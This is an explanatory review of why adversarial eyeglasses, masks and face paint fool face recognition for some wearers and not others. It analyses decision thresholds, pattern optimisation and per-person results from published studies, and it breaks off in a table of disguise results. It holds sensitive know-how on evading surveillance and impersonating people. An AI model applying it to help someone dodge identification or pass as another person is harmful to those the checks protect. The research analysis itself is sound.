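# Why the same adversarial accessory fools face recognition for some people and not for others

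## How face recognition decides, and what counts as fooling it

Face recognition automatically matches a face in an image to a known person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check passports, and police use it to look for suspects in camera footage. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes verification, which compares a face with one claimed identity and returns a yes or a no, from identification, which compares a face with everybody on file and returns a name.

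An adversarial accessory is an object, such as a pair of glasses or a face mask, with a printed pattern that makes face recognition software misidentify its wearer. The pattern may look like decoration, but a computer program has set its colours to disrupt the recognition network. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that printed eyeglass frames could do this, and later attacks used masks, stickers and face paint. Reported success varies a good deal between wearers. To explain why, we first need to know how the software reaches a decision, because what counts as success depends on the decision rule.

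### From camera to score

Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, divide a working face recognition system into five steps. A camera records frames, and a detector finds the faces in them and crops them out. An alignment step then shifts, turns and scales each crop so that landmarks such as the eyes fall at fixed positions. A neural network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images of one person lie close together. Finally, the software compares the new embedding with stored embeddings made from known people's enrolment images.

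Face recognition discards most of the original picture. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes how a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values shrinks to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to one similarity score. Detectors and training methods have improved a lot, but da Hora finds that the sequence of steps has remained remarkably stable.

An accessory can interfere at three of these points. It can stop the detector from finding a face. Sharif and colleagues did this on 19 of 20 photographs by altering pixels of the face, and on all 20 after adding digital accessories such as wigs and glasses. They never tried it with real objects, though, and neural detectors have since overtaken the older type they used. An accessory can also cover or imitate landmarks and so spoil the alignment. Alignment errors carry forward into the embedding. Kilany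 and Mahfouz cite a network whose accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

Most adversarial accessories are designed to change the embedding, the list of numbers the network computes from a face. The system still detects and aligns the face correctly, but the embedding points in a different direction from the wearer's usual one.

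The wearer cannot control the comparison step, but the operator's choices there still change the outcome. Zolfi and colleagues digitally put an ordinary blue surgical mask on photographs of 100 people. The average similarity was 0.40 when the stored embeddings came only from bare faces, and 0.55 for the same faces and mask when the researchers added masked versions of the enrolment images.

### Two decision rules

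Some recognisers are classifiers with a fixed list of people. The network ends in one output per person, and a final calculation turns the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The system names the person with the highest $p_k$. Its operator may set a minimum $p_k$, below which the system names no one. The 2016 eyeglass study attacked networks of this type.

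Other systems, including most current ones, have no fixed list. They keep the embedding $a$ of the new image, compare it with a stored embedding $b$, and usually measure the match by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity $\cos(a,b)$ runs from -1 to 1 and is high when the two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, point in nearly the same direction. In verification, the system accepts the match if the similarity is at least a threshold $\tau$. In identification, the system finds the stored person with the highest similarity and treats the face as unknown if that score is below $\tau$.

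$\tau$ has no natural value. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, reports a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, requires 0.72, although both use the same family of recognition network (ArcFace) and embeddings of the same length. A wearer whose accessory lowers the score to 0.50 would dodge *Drishti* but not *City Sentinel*. Part of the spread in thresholds comes from differences between networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) computed the best threshold for each of 15 networks on a single benchmark. It used squared distance, which equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$ for embeddings of norm one. Converted to cosine similarity, its thresholds run from about 0.16 to 0.46. A similarity of 0.3 is a match for only some of these networks, so raw scores from different studies cannot be compared directly.

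### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means being taken for anyone else or for nobody known, and impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person, the target. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) define success for each in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. In verification, dodging succeeds when the system fails to match two images of the same person, and impersonation succeeds when it matches images of two different people. In identification, dodging succeeds when the system gives any answer except the true name, and impersonation succeeds only when it gives the target's name.

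In a system with a threshold of 0.40, a person without an accessory might score 0.65 against their own enrolment image and 0.05 against the target's. To dodge recognition, they must lower the first score by just over 0.25. To impersonate the target, they must raise the second score by 0.35, and in an identification system it must also exceed the first. If an accessory changes the scores to 0.38 and 0.12, the wearer has dodged recognition but is still 0.28 short of the threshold for impersonation.

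Direction matters as well as the sizes of the two gaps. An embedding can move away from the wearer's own in a great many directions, and any of them works for dodging. Even without an adversarial pattern, covering part of the face helps. In the test by Zolfi and colleagues, a plain blue mask lowered the average similarity to bare-faced enrolment images from 0.73 to 0.40. But impersonation requires moving towards one chosen person's embedding. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have a cosine similarity close to zero, with a typical spread of about 0.04, so a random disturbance will practically never bring an embedding to a similarity of 0.40 with a chosen stranger's.

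Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, but not always. If the wearer's own score in the example rose to 0.75 and the threshold fell to 0.30, dodging would have to remove 0.45, while impersonation would have to add only 0.25. Yang and colleagues call impersonation generally harder, yet in their tests with full knowledge of the network and freedom to alter every pixel, it needed smaller changes than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks. Accessories differ because they can alter only a small area and they hide some of the wearer's face anyway, both of which favour dodging. The wearer's starting score also matters, because a dodging accessory has to overcome the margin, which is the distance between that score and the threshold below it.

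The decision rule also determines whether a successful impersonator has dodged recognition as themselves. In a classifier, the probabilities share a fixed total, so the wearer cannot rank first if the target does. Verification makes each comparison separately, so one image can match two people at once, as Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. They found such images even among unaltered faces. When they made impersonation images on one network and tried them on another, most of those that matched the target still matched the attacker. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) notes that anyone who checked the two best matches instead of only the best might still pick out the original person.

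### How a computer finds the pattern

The search begins with arbitrary colours, drawn digitally onto the accessory in photographs of a face. A program runs the photographs through the network and reads the score to be changed, which is the wearer's own for dodging and the target's for impersonation. Because the network is a long chain of smooth calculations, the program can also work out which small colour change at each spot of the pattern would lower the wearer's score or raise the target's. It makes all these changes at once and repeats the process many times. Using many photographs, and shifting the accessory slightly between rounds, keeps the pattern from depending on a single pose.

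This procedure, gradient descent, usually finds a good pattern but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. So if one wearer's pattern fails and another's works, the system may be harder to fool with the first wearer's face, or the search may have missed a pattern that would have worked.

A tailored pattern is computed from photographs of one person and is meant for that person alone. Using photographs of many people instead produces a universal pattern, which should also work on people whose photographs were not used.

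The program needs the network's internals to trace the effect of each colour through the network, which researchers call the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have them. According to Dong and colleagues, the attacker can instead compute the pattern on another network and hope that it carries over, or query the real system and learn from the scores it returns, or from its decisions alone if it returns no scores. Most papers call attacks that carry over from another network black-box, but Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) call them "grey-box" in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*.

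A pattern computed on one network can be much less effective against another. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed a chevron pattern for face paint on one version of FaceNet, an older network, and laid it digitally over photographs of faces. That network's recognition accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy was still 58% for a residual network not used to compute the pattern, and 36% for TransFace, a newer transformer network. So when a pattern "fails" on a person in a black-box test, the reason may only be that it was weak against the network tested.

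### What "the same perturbation" can mean

Researchers call the change that an attack makes to an image a perturbation. The statement that "the same perturbation" worked on one person and not on another can describe three different situations.

"The same accessory" can mean one physical object, or identical copies of it, worn by many people. Zolfi and colleagues computed a single mask pattern from photographs of 100 people, printed it, and had 30 volunteers walk down the same corridor wearing it. Because the pattern was constant, differences in the volunteers' results come from their faces, the mask's fit, their movements or chance.

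"The same accessory" can mean one frame shape with a different pattern for each person. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, most wearers had frames of the same shape, but a computer generated a different colour pattern for each wearer and purpose. One wearer needed a larger frame to fool one of the networks.

"The same accessory" can also mean one method applied separately to each person, with no shared physical object. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an earlier impersonation attack with lipstick that needs photographs of both the wearer and the target, so every new user has to run the whole computation again. Their own face paint is an intermediate case. They tried three fixed patterns on 20 people, but each face has to be painted separately, and no two applications will be quite alike.

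The best-known figures on differences between people, especially those from the eyeglass study, come from patterns made separately for each wearer. Any two wearers therefore differ in both face and pattern, and for impersonation they usually have different targets too. If their success rates differ, comparing the rates cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

### Counting images, attempts or people

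A success rate also depends on whether one counts images, attempts or people. In the eyeglass study, two of the impersonations worked on only about one image in six. Sharif and colleagues note that this might be enough against a door that allows unlimited tries. If the tries were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten would be $1 - (5/6)^{10}$, or 84%. The same wearer would then have a success rate of 17% per image and 84% per attempt of ten images, and would most likely count as a success in a tally of people who got through at least once. Real images from one session share the lighting and the pose, so they are not independent, and the true rate per attempt could be a good deal lower.

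For dodging, the count tends to shift the other way, since a few recognised frames can make an attempt fail even if it works in the rest. In the corridor experiment, for example, Zolfi and colleagues treated a person as identified once the system had recognised them in 7 of any 10 consecutive frames. Two of their comparison masks were printed with the lower half of an ordinary face, one male and one female.

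| Mask | Frames in which the system did not recognise the wearer | People who stayed unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 94% | 29 of 30 |
| Printed male or female face | about 70% | at most 5 of 30 |

The printed faces hardly stop people from being identified, because a brief cluster of recognised frames at any point in the walk is enough. They look like a fairly good disguise only when the results are counted by frame. The frame figures also exclude frames where the detector found no face, so they would not reflect a mask's success in defeating the detector.

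Pooled frame counts can also hide differences between wearers. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a test in which ten participants walked towards a camera for 60 seconds at a time, with success measured as the share of misidentified frames. If each of the ten contributed the same number of frames, a pooled rate of 90% could mean that the accessory worked in 90% of each person's frames, or that it always worked on nine people and never on the tenth.

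## Eyeglasses made separately for each wearer

Most of the published figures on individual wearers come from three people, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, who co-wrote the 2016 eyeglass study and wore the printed frames themselves. They wore frames again for a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), which also used a separate pattern for each wearer, network and purpose.

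In 2016 the first author was a 24-year-old man, the second a 24-year-old woman and the third a 41-year-old man. Both papers label them $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_C$, but in a different order. $S_A$ is the third author in the 2016 paper and the first author in the 2019 paper, so the rows marked $S_A$ in the two papers are for different men.

### The 2016 results

Sharif and colleagues tested the frames on two classifiers. Both reused most layers of a published network for recognising celebrities, with new final layers trained on about 40 photographs per person. One classifier covered ten people (five from the lab and five celebrities), and the other covered 143 (the three wearers and 140 celebrities).

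The researchers photographed each wearer in five sessions of 30 to 50 images, in a room without exterior windows. The wearer stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved slightly between images. The researchers used the photographs from the first session, taken without frames, to compute the patterns. In each of the other four sessions, the wearer had on a different pair, one for dodging and one for impersonation on each network. Both networks had correctly identified all three wearers in every image from the first session, with a mean probability above 0.85.

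The third author dodged recognition in every image, and the second did so in 97% and 100% of images on the two networks. The first author also dodged in every image on the 143-person network, but his frames failed in every image on the ten-person network. With larger frames, which covered 10% of the image instead of about 6%, he dodged in 80% of images. The network still assigned his true identity an average probability of 0.35, against 0.03 or less for the other two. Sharif and colleagues conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, since he was the only person in its training set who wore them.

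For impersonation, the researchers drew one target at random for each wearer and network. On the ten-person network, the third author passed as Milla Jovovich in 88% of images, and the second author passed as the first author in 88%. The first author again needed the larger frames, and passed as Clive Owen in only 16%. On the larger network, the third author passed as John Malkovich and the first author as Carson Daly in every image, but the second author passed as Colin Powell in only 16%.

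So two of the three people had one target that nearly always worked and another that rarely did. The gap widened when the target's probability also had to reach at least 0.85 on the small network or 0.90 on the large one. Both 16% results fell to zero and the Jovovich result fell to 48%, while Malkovich and Daly stayed at 100%.

The first author's failure to dodge recognition could still have been due to chance, because it involved only one pattern on one network, and he dodged recognition easily on the other.

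### Dodging, three years later

For the follow-up, Sharif and colleagues built four new classifiers. Two used VGG, the same architecture as in their 2016 study, and two used OpenFace, a much smaller network meant for mobile devices. For each architecture, they trained one classifier to recognize ten people and another to recognize 143. Both architectures are now old. OpenFace scored 92.9% on a standard benchmark, while TransFace, one of the networks Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested in 2026, reaches 99.8% on the same photographs.

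In an early check, ordinary-looking glasses drawn digitally onto test photographs made the large VGG network misidentify people in 27% of cases. The researchers therefore added copies of the training photographs with glasses drawn on to the training set. Ordinary glasses then caused errors in at most 5% of cases on the VGG networks, but still in 14% and 22% on the two OpenFace networks.

The three authors then wore two sets of frames, one with patterns from the 2016 method and one with patterns from a new method. In the new method, a second neural network proposes patterns that resemble real frame designs. The new method also accounted for how the frames sat on the wearer's face as the head turned. For each attack, the researchers filmed the wearer moving their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle, then ran about 75 images from the video through the face recognition network.

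The table gives the share of images in which the network failed to name the wearer, for both studies.

| Method and network | First author | Second author | Third author |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016 method, tested in 2016** | | | |
| 10 people | 0% (80% with larger frames) | 97% | 100% |
| 143 people | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **2016 method, rerun in 2019** | | | |
| VGG, 10 people | 0% | 100% | 98% |
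| VGG, 143 people | 0% | 82% | 87% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 36% | 99% | 97% |
| **2019 method** | | | |
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 100% | 100% | 97% |

In the rerun of the 2016 method, the first author dodged recognition in 9% of images on average. The other two averaged about 95%, and neither fell below 82% on any network. The difference seems to depend on the wearer. The first author did badly on two different architectures, with a new pattern each time, so a single unlucky pattern is unlikely to be the cause.

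It isn't a fixed property of his face, though. In 2016 he dodged recognition in every image on a 143-person VGG network, but in 2019, with the same method and a network of the same type and size, he never did. In between, the researchers added the training photographs with glasses and took new pictures of the wearers. Either change might be responsible, but the other two people went through the same changes and their success rates fell by less than 20 points.

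When Sharif and colleagues drew the frames digitally onto single photographs, the 2016 method let all ten people, including the first author, dodge recognition by each of the small networks. Those digital patterns didn't have to be printable or work across a range of head positions. The first author's difficulty must therefore have arisen somewhere between the computed pattern and the camera image, where print colours, fit and movement have an effect.

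With the new method he dodged in 81% to 100% of images, so patterns that worked for him on these networks did exist and the older search had missed them. His result also shows how much one person can affect an average over three. The mean dodging rate across all wearers and networks rose from 67% with the old method to 97% with the new one. The first author gained 86 points and the second and third only 3 or 4 each, so more than nine tenths of the total improvement came from him.

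Some of the difference between the wearers remained with the new frames on. The networks gave the first author's true identity an average probability of about 0.18, compared with about 0.04 for each of the others. He also did worse than the others in a separate test of changing light, in which the researchers placed a lamp to one side and varied the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a brightly lit shop. The second and third authors dodged recognition in every image on all four networks. The first author's success rates ranged from 75% to 100% and averaged 88%. When the researchers computed his patterns without allowing for changes in light, his average fell to 40%. They ran this check only on him, so it is not known whether the others' rates would have fallen as much.

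### Impersonation, three years later

The impersonation results from the new method look quite different. Each cell gives the share of images in which the network named the target.

| Network | First author | Second author | Third author | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% (a colleague) | 100% (Brad Pitt) | 88% (Milla Jovovich) | 96% |
| VGG, 143 people | 89% (Alicia Keys) | 3% (Daniel Radcliffe) | 28% (Ashton Kutcher) | 40% |
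| OpenFace, 10 people | 28% (Brad Pitt) | 98% (the same colleague) | 65% (Brad Pitt) | 64% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 60% (Carson Daly) | 53% (Eva Mendes) | 99% (Aaron Eckhart) | 71% |
| Average | 69% | 64% | 70% | 68% |

The three wearers' average success rates lie within 7 percentage points of one another, but the rates for single attempts range from 3% to 100%, and each wearer's rates span at least 71 points. Differences between the wearers' averages account for less than 1% of the variance among the twelve rates, and differences between the networks account for 38%. The remaining 61% comes from particular combinations of wearer, target and network, or from chance, so a wearer's average is a poor predictor of that person's success with the next target.

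The wearer still matters in some comparisons. On the small OpenFace network, two people had the same target, Brad Pitt. The third author passed as him in 65% of images and the first author in 28%. The third author's face may suit that target better, or his eyeglass pattern may have been better.

Two wearer-target pairs appear in both studies. The third author passed as Milla Jovovich in 88% of images in 2016. In 2019, on the ten-person VGG network, the old method worked in 63% of images and the new one in 88%. The first author passed as Carson Daly in every image in 2016, but in 2019 the old method never worked for this pair and the new one worked in 60% of images. This second pair was tested on a VGG network in 2016 and an OpenFace network in 2019, which may explain why its success rates dropped more than the first pair's.

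With the old method, success at impersonation did depend on the wearer. In the 2019 rerun, the first author failed in every image on all four networks, while the second author averaged 43% and the third 50%. His failures at dodging probably explain this, because an image that is still classified as him can't be classified as the target. With the new method he could dodge recognition, and his impersonation average was as good as the others'.

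### Why twelve attempts settle little

Sharif and colleagues tried each pair of wearer and target only once per network, with one pattern and one video. The 75 or so images from one video are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than 75 separate trials would. If the second author's 3% success rate as Daniel Radcliffe came from a poor search for a pattern, a second pattern might have given 60%. In a regression on all the physical images, success also depended on the angle of the head, so two wearers with equally good patterns could get different rates if they turned their heads differently.

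Replacing failed targets is a more serious problem. When an impersonation failed, mostly because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print, the researchers drew another target at random and tried again. The twelve results in the table come from 22 targets. The first and second authors each tried six, and the third author tried ten, including four on the large OpenFace network before he reached 99% as Aaron Eckhart. If all ten discarded targets counted as complete failures, the averages would be 46% for the first author, 42% for the second and 28% for the third. That is the most pessimistic count, since some of the discarded patterns may have worked in a few images. But it moves the third author from the highest average to the lowest, so the three reported averages could be close partly because failed targets were replaced.

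Chance could also easily hide a true gap of 30 points between two of the wearers, because each person's average comes from four widely scattered results and has a standard error of about 19 points. The dodging results from the old method are much firmer, because the gap there is 86 points and appears on every network.

### Later tests with tailored patterns

Eyeglass frames leave little room for a pattern, which the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) gives as a reason later researchers turned to larger patches and stickers. The newer tests use more recent recognition systems but rarely include results for each person.

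In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers stand in front of a commercial face recognition camera and hold a phone displaying an adversarial pattern near the mouth. The researchers had no access to the camera's software, so they computed the patterns on three other networks. They made five patterns for each volunteer and method and tested each pattern five times. The camera misidentified the volunteer in 56% and 48% of trials with the two versions of their own method, and in 24% to 28% with three earlier methods.

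Unlike the eyeglass studies, this design tests several patterns on each person, so it could show whether a failure comes from the wearer, who would do badly with all five, or from a single unlucky pattern. Because the success rate is near 50%, individual volunteers could also fall well above or below it. But Leonenkova and colleagues give only the pooled rates, so the differences between their volunteers remain unknown.

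Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, tested eyeglasses as a comparison for their own attack with invisible ink. They attacked near-infrared systems, which work in the dark because they illuminate the face with light that people can't see. Volunteers looked up and turned their heads by up to 30 degrees during a 35-second video of about 350 images. The glasses fooled four networks in 100%, 79%, 55% and 23% of images. The 100% rate is weak evidence of the glasses' effectiveness, because ink on random parts of the face fooled the same network in 91% of images. Xie and colleagues don't break the rates down by volunteer, and with so little video, each rate may come from only one or two faces.

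The glasses in that test came from an earlier study that does report results for each person. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) recruited two men and a woman aged 28 to 31. For each person and each of six near-infrared networks, they made one pair for dodging and one for impersonation. They took ten images of the wearer in every pair. They chose the targets at random, and their table of results includes the attempts that failed completely.

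| Wearer | Images with successful dodging | Images with successful impersonation | Range for single impersonation attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 59 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 0 to 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 59 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 1 to 10 of 10 |

The impersonation results show the same pattern as in 2019, this time with no sign that targets were replaced. The wearers' average success rates are close, at 82%, 78% and 73%, but single attempts vary widely. Each person had four attempts that worked in all ten images and at least one that worked in no more than one image.

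The network explains part of this. On a network that its developers had trained to resist such attacks, one wearer succeeded in all ten images, another in one, and another in none. But the first wearer's only complete failure was on a network restricted to 100 people, while the version with the full set of several hundred was fooled in nine of ten images. In digital tests, Cohen and Sharif had found the full version slightly harder to fool by impersonation. The two attempts had different targets and patterns, and either could have outweighed the difference between the networks.

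All three wearers have the same dodging score, 59 out of 60, which leaves little room for a difference to show. With the 2019 method, the eyeglass studies' first author also scored close to the others until the lighting changed. Head movement might separate these three wearers in a similar way. Xie and colleagues reran the attack on one of the networks where Cohen and Sharif had recorded 30 successes in 30 images, and the glasses worked in only 23% of images. The rerun used patterns computed from a front-facing image, which may account for some of the drop. Results for each volunteer under those harder conditions would show whether the success rate fell about equally for everyone or whether the glasses kept working for some people and failed for others.

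## One object worn by many people

When everyone wears the same object, differences in pattern can't explain why it works for some people and not others. Three research teams have computed single patterns meant to work for several people, and a fourth gave 39 people the same ordinary disguises, with no computed pattern.

### Computing one pattern for many faces

The search for a universal pattern has to combine the results from many faces into one measure of success. For their mask, Zolfi and colleagues used five photographs each of 50 men and 50 women. In each round, the program adjusted the colours to lower the average similarity between the masked faces and the same people's stored embeddings. If $s_i(P)$ is the similarity for photograph $i$ with pattern $P$, the program looks for the pattern that minimises

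$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(P)$$

plus a small penalty for abrupt colour changes.

This average does not account for the threshold. Suppose the system recognises anyone who scores above 0.38. One pattern gives three people scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, and another gives all three a score of 0.30. The first pattern has the better average (0.20 against 0.30), but the system still recognises the third person, while the second pattern hides all three. Averaging particularly disadvantages a person with an unusual face. If a redder spot would lower that person's score and a bluer spot would lower everyone else's, the bluer spot gives the lower average.

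In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues used a different objective, which depends only on the person whom the pattern affects least. With $\ell_i(P)$ as the network's error on person $i$, the program looks for

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{i}\ \ell_i(P)$$

This keeps the program from improving the average with a pattern that fails for one person, but can fail when no pattern works on one of the faces. The program then keeps adjusting the pattern for that face, and hiding the others does not improve its score.

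### How much is lost by sharing a pattern

Tong and colleagues measured how the share of people who dodge recognition changes as more people use the same pattern. They trained five networks to recognise 100 people and took one test photograph of each person. They divided the photographs into groups of 1, 5, 10 or 20 and computed one pattern for each group, using full knowledge of the network. The table gives the results.

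| Network | Glasses, 1 person | Glasses, 5 | Glasses, 10 | Glasses, 20 | Mask, 1 person | Mask, 5 | Mask, 10 | Mask, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 99% | 91% | 52% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 100% | 96% | 44% | 8% | 99% | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 99% | 81% | 38% | 7% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 72% |
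| ArcFace, 101 layers | 98% | 71% | 19% | 2% | 99% | 92% | 90% | 67% |

Almost everyone could dodge recognition with a pattern of their own. When 20 people shared one pair of glasses, the average success rate across the five networks fell from 99% to 20%. Most of these failures happened because the shared pattern was a compromise among 20 people, not because their faces were resistant.

Masks lost much less when shared, and a mask shared by 20 people still worked for 71% of them on average. Masks cover more of the face, which leaves more room for a pattern and hides more of the wearer's features. It is hard to tell how much the covering alone contributed without figures for a plain mask on the same photographs. Stickers on the forehead and cheeks did worst. Tailored stickers worked for at least 91% of people on every network, but stickers shared by 20 people worked for nobody on the three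 ArcFace networks.

Tong and colleagues tested each pattern digitally, on the same photographs they had used to compute it. New photographs of the same people would probably give lower rates. However, their choice of objective may have made shared patterns look less effective than they can be, because one resistant face can weaken the pattern for the whole group. The mask figures for the 18-layer and 101-layer networks are identical in all four columns, which may be a copying error.

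### Ten pairs of glasses for everyone else

Sharif and colleagues tested whether shared glasses would work on people whose photographs had not been used to compute the patterns. They used their two 143-person networks and chose two photographs of each person, one for computing patterns and one for testing. To make dodging harder, they picked the photographs that both networks recognised most confidently. They computed patterns from up to 100 randomly chosen people, tried the patterns on the rest, and repeated this five times with different people.

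Ten pairs of glasses computed from 100 people let 92% of the remaining people dodge recognition by the VGG network and 94% by the OpenFace network. Five pairs computed from only five people worked for more than half of the remaining people.

A person counts as a success in these figures if any of the ten pairs works for them, so the figures don't measure how many people a single pair would hide. If each pair worked for only 22% of people, independently of the other pairs, at least one of the ten would work for $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or 92%, of people. The share per pair could be even lower if each pair worked for a different group of people. A wearer would also need to know which of the ten to put on.

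The researchers generated 100 designs and looked for the ten that together fooled the network on the most test photographs. Using the same photographs to choose the glasses and to score them also raises the result. A set chosen beforehand would probably work for fewer people.

When Sharif and colleagues used 50 or more people, they first sorted them into groups of ten with similar embeddings and computed separate glasses for each group, reasoning that one pattern would work more easily for similar people. They did this mainly to improve the glasses' appearance, since patterns computed for many people at once had stopped looking like real glasses. Members of the team judged by eye that grouping helped, but participants in an online survey still took the universal glasses for real designs only 38% of the time, compared with 52% for digital glasses made for one person's dodging. Their reasoning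 about similar faces is plausible, but these results are weak evidence that grouping helps more people to dodge.

The computation used 100 people, which left 43 for testing, so about three of them resisted all ten pairs. The averages can't show whether the same few people resisted in all five repetitions. If they did, that would suggest something lasting about their faces, at least for that network.

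Another test suggests that a person's resistance to the glasses depends heavily on the network. Of the successful attacks with universal glasses computed on the VGG network, 82% also worked on the OpenFace network. Only 26% of the successful attacks with glasses computed on OpenFace also worked on VGG, so most people whom those glasses hid from OpenFace would not have been hidden from VGG.

These tests all used photographs. Sharif and colleagues didn't try universal glasses on real wearers because they would have needed more people than they could manage.

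### One mask on thirty people

Zolfi and colleagues tested a universal mask pattern on real wearers, after first drawing it digitally on photographs of 200 people they had not used to compute it. In the photographs, average similarity to the stored embeddings fell from about 0.7 with a bare face to about 0.1 with the universal mask. Masks tailored to each person lowered it by only about another 0.1. The threshold in the later corridor test was 0.38, so that extra reduction would matter only for people whose scores with the universal mask were still unusually high.

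Part of the reduction comes from covering the face. A plain blue mask brought the average down to 0.55, and a printed ordinary face brought it to about 0.45. The computed pattern accounts for the further drop to 0.1. It beat the printed faces on almost all of the 200 people, but on a few an ordinary printed face did at least as well.

Here, it seemed to matter little whether the wearers resembled the people whose photographs were used to compute the mask. Zolfi and colleagues computed one mask from photographs of men only and another from photographs of women only. The men's mask lowered the women's average to 0.10, and the women's mask lowered the men's to 0.15, close to the result of the mixed mask. A mask, unlike narrow glasses, may have room for a pattern that works on very different faces. Gender is only a rough measure of similarity, though, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage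 from grouping people by their embeddings.

In the corridor test, 15 men and 15 women wore the adversarial mask in paper and fabric versions, as well as four control masks: plain blue, random colours and the two printed faces. The system identified one of the 30 volunteers (3.34%) in the fabric adversarial mask and at least 25 (83.34%) in each control mask.

The mask worked for 29 of the 30 volunteers and failed for one. That person may have had an unusual face or a badly fitting mask, or the frames may have been unusual by chance. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and with only 30 people, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in six.

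The frame counts show that the mask did not hide the remaining 29 volunteers equally well. The system recognised the wearer in 5.7% of frames with the fabric mask. If everyone contributed the same number of frames, one person's walk would account for only 3.3% of them, so at least one other volunteer must have been recognisable in some frames without reaching the seven out of ten that counted as identification.

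Zolfi and colleagues also digitally replaced the adversarial mask with a plain blue one in the videos of people wearing it. The system then recognised the wearer in 57% of frames, close to the 53% with a real blue mask. The faces and walks hadn't changed, so the printed colours must have caused most of the adversarial mask's effect.

A pattern this strong is not very useful for comparing wearers, because nearly everyone gets the same result. A weaker pattern would separate them more. In digital tests, a mask computed on the MagFace network gave an average similarity of 0.07 on that network, but 0.26 and 0.20 on two others. At those higher averages, more people should score near the threshold, which would make it easier to see who stays recognisable.

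### The same disguises without a computed pattern

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, without discussing what the software could or couldn't do. The designers produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 and made seven disguises. Three were snoods, fabric tubes pulled up over the face, with different printed designs. The others were safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera, and two hats that shine light onto the face.

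In July 2023, the researchers tested these on 39 people, who walked towards a camera positioned as it would be at a passport gate. Each person walked once with a bare face and once in each of ten disguise conditions, with the glasses and hats counted as separate conditions when switched on and when switched off. The database held one frontal photograph of each person. The researchers ran the 429 videos through 54 combinations of detector, recognition network and distance measure, and took the name that came up most often in a video as the system's answer.

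Large differences between individuals appeared before anyone put on a disguise. Among the 22 white participants, the systems missed the hardest person to identify, a man, about eight times as often as the easiest, a woman. The ratio was about five among the nine participants from India and seven among the eight from Nigeria. Petrelli and colleagues looked for an explanation in the videos and found none. The hardest people to identify had even paused in front of the camera for a few seconds, which gave it plenty of time to focus.

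The researchers conclude that some faces are harder to identify than others. That may well be right, but all 54 combinations used the same walk and enrolment photograph for each person, so an untypical photograph would lower that person's score every time. A second photograph taken on another day would have been a useful check. The researchers did try adding four frames from the bare-faced video to each person's database entry, using two of the best combinations. Accuracy on the bare-faced videos fell by about 20%, even though the added images came from those videos. They suspect that the extra images brought different people's entries closer together.

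With the disguises on, the same man was still among the hardest white participants to identify, now joined by two others. He remained hard to identify when the object changed, as one would expect of a wearer effect. But this doesn't show that disguises work especially well on him, because if a disguise lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the people with the lowest starting scores would still drop below the threshold first.

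### New software, same faces

In January 2024, Petrelli and colleagues ran the same videos through three newer recognition networks. Since the faces, disguises and walks were identical, any change in the results must come from the software. They later enlarged the database from the 39 participants to about 3,000 people and tested one of the new systems again. The table gives the share of the 22 white participants, the largest group, that the system identified correctly. The first two columns use the best combination for each disguise in each year, which overstates the software's accuracy because a real operator would have to choose a single combination.

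| Disguise | Best in 2023 | Best in 2024 | One 2024 system, 39 people on file | Same system, about 3,000 on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
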